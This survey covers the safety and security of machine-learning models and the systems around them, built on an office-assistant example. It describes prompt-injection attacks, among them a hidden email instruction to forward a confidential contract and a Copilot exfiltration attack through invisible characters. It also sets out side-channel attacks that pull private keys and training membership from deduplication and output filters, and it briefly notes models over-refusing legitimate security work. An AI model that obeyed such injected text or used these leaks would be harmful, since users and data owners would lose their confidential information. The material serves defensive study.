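# Safety and Security of Machine-Learning Models Together with the Systems Built Around Them

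## Models, AI systems and the security terms used here

The safety and security of machine-learning systems is a field of research on how trained models, together with the software and people around them, can cause harm, and how engineers can prevent it. Machine learning produces a program by fitting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. A company that deploys a model usually connects it to databases, filters, servers, other programs and staff, and a failure can start in any of these or in the connections between them. The field takes its account of the model from machine-learning research and much of the rest from computer security, a discipline that developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s.

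A *model* is the trained component alone, a function from inputs to outputs. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An *AI system* is a model plus everything that runs it, supplies or filters its inputs, and filters or acts on its outputs. People tend not to distinguish the two in everyday speech because one brand name usually covers both.

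### One request through an office assistant

Suppose Ruth has an assistant that can read her email and the documents her colleagues share with her, and can send email in her name. Such products are on the market. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) describes one that sends messages, forwards whole threads with their attachments and searches an organisation's files. Ruth types, "Send Tom the latest draft of the Halden contract."

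Before her sentence reaches the model, software searches her mailbox and shared folders for relevant material, a step called retrieval. It finds the draft and some emails from people called Tom. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant this example draws on, the search covers only what the signed-in user already has permission to open.

Next, during input processing, a program joins several things into one long text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, the retrieved passages and Ruth's words. It may also run a filter over them, often a smaller model trained to flag harmful content.

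The software then calls the model by passing it the text, picks a token from the probabilities that come back, adds the token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model contributes only text, in this case a short reply to Ruth and a structured line that names a tool, an address and a file. It has no mailbox and cannot send anything.

An output filter examines that text before the software acts on it. Microsoft lists content classifiers, checks for security, compliance and privacy, and the generation of commands at this stage. Ordinary code then makes the tool call by reading the structured line and sending the email. Some products require a person's approval first. In a preview version of Cowork, for example, Microsoft has the user approve each action. A system is an *agent* if its software returns the result of each tool call to the model and gets another call, repeating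 this until the task is complete.

Finally, the Copilot software stores the exchange in Ruth's chat history. Some assistants also save notes about the user and insert them into later prompts, so a sentence that enters the system on Monday can affect a request on Friday.

The model does one of these jobs, and the vendor can replace it. Copilot runs on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft chooses the model for each feature. A *safeguard* is any component added to prevent harmful behaviour, whether inside or outside the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the model's parameters. Filters, permission checks and Ruth's approval button are outside the model, which is one reason many researchers want to analyse the whole system at once.

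### Harm by accident and harm by attack

Suppose the Halden contract is confidential and the assistant sends it to Tom, a man at a rival firm. This could happen by accident if retrieval returns both him and the company's lawyer, who is also called Tom, and the model fills in the wrong address. The rival could also cause it deliberately. He sends Ruth an email with an instruction in white text below his signature for any assistant that reads it to forward drafts of the Halden contract to him. When Ruth asks for a summary of her inbox, the instruction enters the prompt with everything else, and the model produces the tool call that sends him the same file.

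In this report, *safety* concerns harm that arises without an attacker, and *security* concerns harm that an attacker seeks. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both, and researchers who write in English disagree about which includes the other. Qi, Huang and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) by separating two questions. The first is what needs protection. Safety work has traditionally protected the outside world from the system, while security work has protected the system, its data and its functions from malicious outsiders. The second is whether the analysis assumes an adversary. The definitions used here follow the second question because its answer changes the engineering most.

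The two questions usually have the same answer, but not always. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research point out that a chatbot's instructions for a bomb tend to be naive and impractical, so the danger to the world is small. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a property of the system and that breaking it is a security failure in its own right, worth studying before more capable models make such failures more dangerous. That seems right, though it also means that a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of how much harm would follow.

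An adversary also changes the mathematics. Write L(θ, x) for the harm done when a system with design θ meets an input x. Safety work typically looks for the θ that minimizes the *average* of L over the inputs of ordinary use, while security work looks for the θ that minimizes the *largest* value of L over all the inputs an attacker could supply. A very rare input adds almost nothing to the average but can determine the maximum by itself. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times but that an attacker who controls the trigger can exploit every time. Ruth's employer might tolerate one misaddressed email in a million, but if the rival finds out which wording causes the mix-up, he will use it.

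A good result of one kind is therefore weak evidence about the other. Refusal training and filters reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks still get past them. Qi and colleagues object to dismissing such safeguards for that reason alone, and they cite work on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped against everyday image corruption. Security researchers heavily discount a defence once a single *adaptive attacker* gets through, meaning one who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Any claim of security therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can do and know. For the white-type email, the threat model is roughly that the asset is the contract and the attacker is an outsider who can send Ruth messages but cannot log in as her or alter the model.

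The line between safety and security is sometimes blurred. Casual users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay provocative messages in 2016, partly for amusement, and it is hard to say whether that was an attack. But mentioning only one of the two can lead people to overlook the other. American makers of medical devices already worked under risk-management rules for safety, yet Qi and colleagues note that it took guidance from the Food and Drug Administration in 2014 and legislation in 2022 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity.

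### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, the attacker starts with a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the label changes. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the model's error, then shift each one slightly in whichever direction increases the error. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect, but a picture has many pixels and the effects add up. Text models have the same weakness, and Qi and colleagues point out that the filters around a model do too, since many filters are themselves trained classifiers.

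*Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The rival's white type was an example. A jailbreak normally comes from the user, whereas an injected instruction comes from a third party, and the user may be the victim. The weakness arises in the input-processing step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, attributes it to the fact that a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to separate them. The paper also describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security researcher J. Rehberger published in 2024. The attacker sends a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asks Copilot about the message, for example to summarize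 it, the prompt directs Copilot to look up sensitive information, encode it in invisible characters and place it inside a harmless-looking link. If the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker, who needs no access to the model's internals.

### Terms from systems security

Computer scientists faced the problem of unauthorised use long ago, when many people began to share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the design principles that are now considered classical. A secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorised use, and proving that it does would require showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. No known method did this for large systems, so Saltzer and Schroeder collected rules from experience, which they wrote "serve best as warnings".

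A *trust boundary* is a place where data or requests pass between components that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the boundary between a user program's memory and that of the kernel, the core of an operating system. Anything that crosses a trust boundary may need to be checked for who sent it, what the sender is allowed to do, and whether the data is well formed. An email from outside the company crosses a trust boundary when the assistant copies it into the prompt.

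The *security policy* states explicitly which actions and information flows are allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline, where a reservation agent may make bookings and cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list, but only for his own flights. On a phone, the policy is the screen of switches that lets a map app use the location but not the contacts.

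The *reference monitor* is the component that applies the policy. It checks each request against the policy before the request is carried out. For example, when a program on a laptop tries to open a file, the operating system first checks whether the user may read it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard. The term is slightly older than this image. *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" on evaluating secure computers, traces it to a report that James P. Anderson's company produced for the US Air Force in October 1972.

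*Complete mediation* requires the reference monitor to check every request. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Phones can have gaps in mediation. If an app cannot use the satellite receiver but can open the user's photographs, and the photographs contain the coordinates of where she took them, the app can learn where she has been without asking for her location.

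The *trusted computing base (TCB)* consists of the components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes hardware, firmware and software. On a laptop, the processor and the kernel are in the TCB, but the word processor is not. A bug in the word processor may ruin a document, whereas a bug in the kernel may give every program access to every file. Engineers try to keep the TCB small enough to inspect and hard to tamper with. "Trusted" means that the rest of the system relies on a component, whether or not the component deserves it. If only the model's own judgement prevents the Halden contract from being sent to a stranger's address, the model is in the TCB, even if nobody meant to put it there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this diagnosis of Copilot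 in the 2024 attack.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. A torch app, for example, does not need access to the address book. Android applies the rule when it prevents one app from accessing another's files. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it serves safety as much as security. Ruth's assistant follows the rule poorly. Limiting its search to her permissions keeps her out of other people's files, but a request to summarise one email can still reach everything she can open. Such limits also do not control where the contents go after a permitted read, which is the purpose of information flow control.

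Their list has six more principles:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, since ordinary use will not reveal an unwanted path and people have to find it by inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: begin with no access and list what is allowed. A mistake then shows up as a refusal, which somebody will notice.
- Open design: rely on secret keys or passwords and never on a secret design.
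- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys held apart, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share, because it can leak information from one to another.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly out of habit.

*Work factor* is the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea from physical security, listed it separately from their eight principles, and warned that it applies only imperfectly to computers. It works well for passwords. Four letters allow 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations. Someone who types one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, but a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second, so a password that is adequate against the typist gives almost no protection against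 the computer. Work factor is harder to estimate for the many mechanisms that attackers can defeat only through an implementation error or a hardware fault, because nobody can reliably predict how long finding one will take. Trained safeguards raise a similar difficulty. A filter that learned its rule from examples has no equivalent of the 26⁴ count, so people know its work factor largely from the time and money attackers have so far needed to defeat it.

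## The case for analysing models and their software together

### What a security team found in deployed products

Since nobody can count the work factor of a trained model, researchers who studied attacks on neural networks (the type of model behind image classifiers and chatbots) usually measured something narrower, called *robust accuracy*. This is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each one slightly. The attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, ‖x′ − x‖ is a distance between them, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is a limit that the researchers choose.

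Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argued that a good score of this kind does little to protect a deployed product. Most of them worked at Microsoft Research, and their team had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They wrote that most attackers who matter to such systems cannot make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and that those who can have no reason to keep the changes tiny. An attacker who controls the image that reaches a cloud service can replace it with another picture, and one who lacks that control can still tamper with the scene in front of the camera. In a demonstration that the paper cites, researchers made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road. Neither kind of attack is limited to changes within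 ε, so a guarantee about robust accuracy does not cover them.

The flaws the team found were often in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. The paper describes this only in general terms, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose an office door relies on two models. One scores how likely it is that the camera sees a live face and not a photograph, and the other scores how likely it is that the face is Ruth's. The code opens the door whenever the two scores average more than 0.5. A good photograph of Ruth scores 0.1 for being alive and 0.99 for being Ruth, which averages 0.545, so the door opens even though both models gave the right answer. A more accurate face-matching model would score the photograph even higher, which is why Evtimov and colleagues say that better component models do not fix such errors.

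Models in these products also worked on each other's outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data they could not handle properly. An input designed by an attacker then compromised the full system. Even when an input was merely odd, the later models and code behaved unpredictably, which revealed information that an attacker could use in the next attempt. Checking inputs first is standard practice in software, but the team found that the checks in front of models were less robust and more improvised than the models themselves. For many applications nobody could define a valid input, and training data for the checks was scarce. A standard collection for detecting faked speech had 18,000 recordings, compared with more than 65,000 in a standard collection for recognising speech.

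Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank card locks after too many wrong PINs. They also noticed that objects built to fool a vision model worked in only some frames of a video, so software could treat an answer that changes between frames as a sign of attack. Both measures make attacks harder without changing the model.

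The model was often the hardest part to change. Downstream code expected its outputs to follow a certain pattern, and a system that processed stored outputs had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had produced enough data of its own. Engineers therefore could not patch the model quickly, and known vulnerabilities stayed open for long periods. The team found it more practical to leave the model alone and surround it with defences that engineers could replace quickly.

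The paper reports experience without naming products or giving counts, so outsiders cannot check its claims that things happen "often" or "seldom". Much of its detail concerns vision systems that predate chatbots. It does establish that some serious flaws cannot be found by testing models one at a time.

### Whether safety can belong to a model

Evtimov and colleagues were concerned with attackers who make a system malfunction. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it is also a mistake to look at the model alone when nothing malfunctions. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse, in which someone uses an otherwise harmless output to cause harm.

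Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open a link. Many honest emails do the same. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the person asking a model to write the email doesn't need to include that page in the request. Because the model cannot distinguish this request from an honest one, it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write honest emails too. They apply the same reasoning to biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and to disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

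They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the outputs arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses in the case of phishing. They also favour reviewing a customer's account history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's purpose than one does.

They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them, and they put outputting memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff, and many developers make it.

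That concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. Let p be the share of requests of some type that come from people who mean harm, H the harm that each refusal to such a person prevents, and B the benefit lost each time the model refuses somebody else. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart should refuse the whole type only if

pH > (1 − p)B.

For emails, p is tiny and H is modest, because criminals can write their own. For sexual images of children, B is zero. Nudes fall in between, and developers who refuse them have judged B to be small. When a model lacks context, its refusals also block legitimate uses, and whether that loss outweighs the harm prevented depends on the type of request.

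Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024). He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. His position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the titles suggest. He addresses where an intervention can do some good, while they ask whether anyone can judge safety without knowing the context, and they say outright that training models to refuse is not useless. Refusals can reduce harm even if they don't justify calling the model "safe".

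Later work gives each side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that models without context would turn away harmless users, and Scale Labs describes this happening to security staff who ask for help defending their own systems. One remedy it proposes is to treat a user's authorisation as a signal from the system and not just as text in the prompt. That makes sense, because anyone can type that they are authorised, but a login server can check whether they are. It also means a model can make better decisions once the software around it supplies trustworthy context.

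*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, a position paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), supports O'Keefe's position. It sorts the ways of restricting a model's behaviour into three layers, all of which a developer can use: the choice of training data, changes to the model's parameters or internal representations, and guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions after deployment.

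Agents complicate the phishing example. If one agent builds the false login page and then writes the email that links to it, the model has access to both halves of the scheme and could refuse. A careful criminal would split the work between two accounts, so the argument still applies to some attackers, but not to all. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. In those cases the user is not hiding a purpose from the system, and the software may have a reliable record of which text came from a stranger.

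### Treating the model as untrusted

For agents, the case for looking beyond the model comes mainly from two works by overlapping groups of security researchers. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (December 2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues set out to examine the security of systems from end to end. They observe that the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base in many agents, and that it is poorly suited to that role.

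The report uses the NX ("no-execute") bit as a comparison for training a model never to do something. This hardware feature marks a region of memory as data. The processor never runs anything in that region as a program, so an attacker who manages to write instructions there cannot run them. If the NX bit worked only 99% of the time, an attacker would keep trying until he found the other 1%. Training gives this weaker kind of guarantee, because it holds with a probability that depends on the input, which the attacker helps to choose. The report calls building provable defences on such a base challenging and perhaps impossible. It recommends making models more robust and combining them with system controls and user decisions.

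*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, published in May 2026 and since revised, takes a stronger position. It proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a program. An operating system uses a reference monitor to refuse forbidden requests, without trying to determine whether the program is malicious. In an agent, the model could likewise produce any tool call, and a reference monitor outside the model would check each one. A forbidden call that the monitor blocks would not count as a security violation.

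Suppose Ruth's employer adopts a rule that drafts of the Halden contract may go only to addresses on an approved list. The rule stops both the rival's white-type instruction and the accident with the two Toms, because the monitor checks the address regardless of why the model chose it. The position paper's requirements are meant to work this way, whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a goal that the model acquired in training. Because the argument assumes nothing about the model, it should still hold after the vendor replaces the model. This is a considerable advantage for a product such as Copilot, which runs on models from two companies, because nobody has to repeat the whole argument for each new model.

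Designers must also treat the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, so the monitor must handle any request the model can produce. Tightening the rules is predictable. If the policy's meaning stays fixed and its enforcement works, removing a permission does not allow anything that was previously forbidden. Retraining offers no such assurance, since changing the parameters can alter the model's behaviour on any input.

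Both works use the same eleven published attacks on commercial agents as evidence. The attacks show convincingly that the products lacked controls which security engineers would consider basic. They are weaker evidence of how useful the agents would remain with those controls in place, and both works list writing a suitable policy for each task as an unsolved problem. A list of approved addresses is easy to write for one contract, but rules for an assistant that may receive any request are much harder to write.

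### Whether a robust model would be enough

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if models reliably ignored injected instructions, and in 2026 some came a good deal closer to doing so. The best evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives these figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the passage. The previous version, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%.

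Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack on web-browsing agents succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios.

These results weaken the claim in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that attackers always seem to get past a model's defences without much more effort. The drop from 20% to 2% means that attackers need substantially more effort, at least on this benchmark. But if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, the result of zero would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. That result is also evidence about the model alone only if Anthropic ran the tests without its other safeguards.

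If each attempt succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows. The table compares this probability with the reported rates. The rates for the older Opus 4.5 come from a different test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, so they are not comparable with the other two rows.

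| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are lower, most likely because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while attacks succeed easily in others. Repeated attempts against one target therefore bring diminishing returns, but an attacker can move on to other targets. If the 0.2% rate carried over to real mailboxes, one malicious email to each of 10,000 people whose assistants read it would succeed about 20 times. The number of attempts the attacker gets depends on the system, for instance on whether the mail server quarantines the remaining copies after the first alarm. Evtimov and colleagues recommended this lockout in 2020.

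The same model can also be much more vulnerable to attack in one system than in another. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment with no additional safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attacks was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw results for only one of these systems would badly misjudge the security of the other.

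Attack success rates also depend on the attacker. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% for an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. In browser tests that Anthropic published, improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. That was a larger proportional reduction than the drop from 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 alone to 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone.

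*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models greatly reduce successful attacks and that outside controls add expense and reduce speed and usefulness. It gives two reasons for not relying on the model alone. First, a model's behaviour can vary between runs, and even a model with no randomness can go wrong when an attacker changes the input. Better training makes this less serious, as the Opus 5 figures show. Second, natural language is ambiguous, and better training helps less with this. If a user writes "Send Tom the latest draft" and there are two Toms, a model that ignored every injected instruction could still pick the wrong one. A correct written rule about who may receive the draft would prevent it from going to the wrong Tom.

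A 0.2% failure rate may well be good enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for Ruth to read, and elaborate controls might not be worth building. The same rate is probably too high for an assistant that can send confidential files without asking her. The objection that very capable models will break out of their controls is separate, and its strength depends on how well engineers build those controls.

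The position paper does not cover how to prevent models from hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact), being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or deceiving, nor does it cover broader questions of existential risk. A reference monitor can block a forbidden action that any of these leads to, but some of the harm involves no forbidden action. If Ruth asks for a summary of the Halden contract and the model invents a termination clause, the assistant has only displayed text to a user who is allowed to read the file, so the monitor has nothing to block.

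## Failures that arise between components

A component can pass all its own tests and still cause harm when connected to others. Evtimov and colleagues saw this when one model passed invalid inputs to the next. Safeguards can cause harm this way too, including some meant to protect privacy. A model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so developers delete repeated documents before training and block outputs that match the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that both measures can help an attacker extract private information.

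A *side channel* is a way for a system to reveal information that its intended output does not carry. The best-known side channels are physical, such as the power a chip draws. Debenedetti and colleagues studied leaks from ordinary software functions and found them in training-data filters, input preprocessing, output filters, and filters on users' queries. These leaks resemble the error messages that have helped attackers break otherwise sound encryption. The study's attacker can send queries and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. The attacker usually knows which components the system has and, in some attacks, can add records to the training data.

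The attacker usually wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called *membership inference*. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' scans, learning this reveals who was a patient. Most records are not in any given training set, so an attack that often raises false alarms is useless. The researchers therefore measured the share of members an attack found while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of non-members.

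### Components that leak training data

Models are much more likely to memorise a record that appears many times, so developers remove duplicates. Suppose the clinic's software deletes every copy of a duplicated scan. An attacker who has one of Ruth's scans adds it to the training data with a wrong label. If the scan was already in the data, the software deletes both copies. Otherwise the attacker's copy stays, and the model learns the wrong label. After training, the attacker submits the scan to the model. If the output shows no sign of the wrong label, the attacker can infer that Ruth was a patient.

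Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, where it found 98.0% of members. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack they tried found 6.3%, even with eight added records for each target.

The attack found only 40.9% of members when the software kept one copy from each group of exact duplicates, because the attacker's copy survived half the time. But many systems also remove near-duplicates. The attacker can make eight pictures that each resemble the target closely enough to count as its duplicates, but do not resemble one another that closely. The software keeps all eight if the target is absent, but if the target is present, it groups them with the target and keeps a single picture. This version found 90.4% of members. It still worked when the attacker's estimate of the similarity threshold was off by 2%, so making the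 threshold slightly random would not prevent it.

These rates come from small classifiers that were trained on each picture 100 times, which encourages memorisation. The rates would probably be lower for a large language model that is trained on most of its text only a few times. The attacker must also already have the record and be able to add material to the training data. Adding material is not hard if the developer collects the data from the public web.

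Defences against tampering with training data can leak private information in the same way. In *federated learning*, many devices train a shared model by sending it updates without sharing their data. One defence gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, since an attacker who controls several devices tends to send similar ones. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attacker who joined the training with pictures of the same person who appeared in the target's data. If the target was taking part, the defence suppressed both sets of updates and the model failed to learn the attacker's pictures. The attacker could therefore tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who did not exploit the defence. The experiment had only five ordinary participants.

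The preprocessing leak exposes the list of tokens that a language model uses. Developers build this list from strings that are common in a body of text, so it can contain private words if the text was private. A model also accepts only a limited number of tokens, and software cuts off the rest. The attacker writes "My favorite color is red", adds a long run of one repeated string, and then asks for the colour. If the string is a single token, everything fits and the model answers "red". If it takes two tokens, the run is twice as long and the software cuts off the first sentence. By testing one string after another, researchers recovered the whole token list of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including the usernames of several Reddit users. This took about 820 million queries, too many to be practical against most paid services. Finding out how a model divides a chosen text takes far fewer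 queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte.

Output filters reveal more directly what is in the training data. Some coding assistants have a filter that blocks any output matching the training data, so if such a system produces a passage, it was not in that data. An attacker can test a passage by repeating it several times in the prompt and stopping partway through the last copy. A capable model will nearly always complete the pattern, so if the system does not, the filter has probably blocked the passage because it was in the training data.

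Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant whose filter design was not public. They took dated changes to tqdm, a popular open-source library, and checked which ones Copilot could reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce every sampled change made after October 2021 but only some of the earlier ones. They concluded that OpenAI had stopped collecting training data around that month, which matches the date for its other models of the period. The date is not very sensitive, and the method misjudged several earlier changes, probably because the filter also blocked approximate matches. Still, outsiders learned something about the training data of a product with millions of users just by using it.

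The team's most worrying result came from a simulation with private keys, the long random strings that give access to servers. They built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of freely available language models, and added 1,000 keys to the list of text to block. The attack did not require the models to have memorised the keys. It started from the standard first line of a key file, tested possible next tokens and kept those that the filter blocked. It recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The success rate was almost the same for a model with 125 million parameters as for one with 2.7 billion, as expected if the keys came from the filter.

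If a key has L tokens with V possibilities each, guessing it blindly takes up to Vᴸ attempts, but an attacker who can use the filter to confirm one token at a time needs only about V × L. Developers can prevent this leak by removing keys from the data before they build the filter, but that works only for secrets they can recognise.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Take two data sets, S and S′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. In the definition given by Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, a randomised training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

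P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, seeing the trained model can raise someone's odds that Ruth's record was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε. If he starts at even odds and ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise.

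DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers the data it receives, which is not always the data that people supplied. Suppose an attacker adds ten records that are near-duplicates of Ruth's but not of each other, and the software deletes every record that has a near-duplicate before training. The software deletes all eleven records if Ruth's is present, but keeps the attacker's ten if it is absent. Including Ruth's record in the original data therefore changes the data that DP-SGD receives by ten records.

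To find out what the guarantee is now worth, start from one cleaned data set and add the ten records one at a time. Each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so ten steps can change it by

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(10ε).

With N records the factor is e^(Nε), a rule known as *group privacy*. For ε = 1 and N = 10, the bound goes from 2.7 to about 22,000, and the attacker's 73% becomes more than 99.99%. A δ of 0.00001 also grows, to about 0.13.

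The proof gives only an upper bound on the privacy loss, and a real attack might achieve far less. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measured the loss with 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image. They trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some on data that had included the target before deduplication and some on data that had not. They then used the attack's success to estimate how large the true ε of the whole system must be.

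| ε promised for training alone | e^ε | ε of the whole system, at least | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 17 | 24 million |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 3.6 billion |

Counting successes among 128 models cannot establish an ε much above 5, since ln 128 ≈ 4.9. These estimates must therefore also depend on statistical assumptions, so their exact values deserve some caution. The conclusion does not depend on the exact values, since even an ε of 5 would violate a guarantee of ε = 1.

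A filter that blocks memorised text voids the model's differential privacy guarantee. If the presence of one training record determines whether the system can produce a certain output, that output has zero probability in one case and positive probability in the other, and no finite ε bounds the ratio.

Leaving the duplicates in does not solve the problem, because ten copies of a record can jointly have the same e^(10ε) effect. For this reason, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, hold that developers need deduplication even with differential privacy. Debenedetti and colleagues also recommend it in practice, because the leakage from repeated data is so severe. Developers therefore have to accept a risk from attackers in return for a large reduction in accidental memorisation, unless they find a private way to remove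 duplicates.

Hu and colleagues tried to bound the privacy loss of the whole process, including deduplication. For some simple private methods, their bound with deduplication is ε(1 + p), where p is up to twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. This bound grows about as fast as the group-privacy estimate. Replacing each group with its average lowers the bound to ε(1 + ηp), where η is the distance within which records count as near-duplicates. With p = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is 2ε instead of 11ε.

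They also consider data in which adding one record would remove all the others. They think such cases are rarely of practical interest, and suggest that software refuse to produce a result for them, as long as the decision to refuse is itself private. But an attacker can create such a case on purpose, so the refusal is the part of their proposal that matters for security.

More recent work states the limits of its guarantees more carefully. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy throughout its main training. The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after software has selected and packed the documents. One document can appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. For a sequence that occurs seven times, group privacy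 therefore raises the factor e^ε from e² (about 7.4) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million). The guarantee also doesn't cover the token list.

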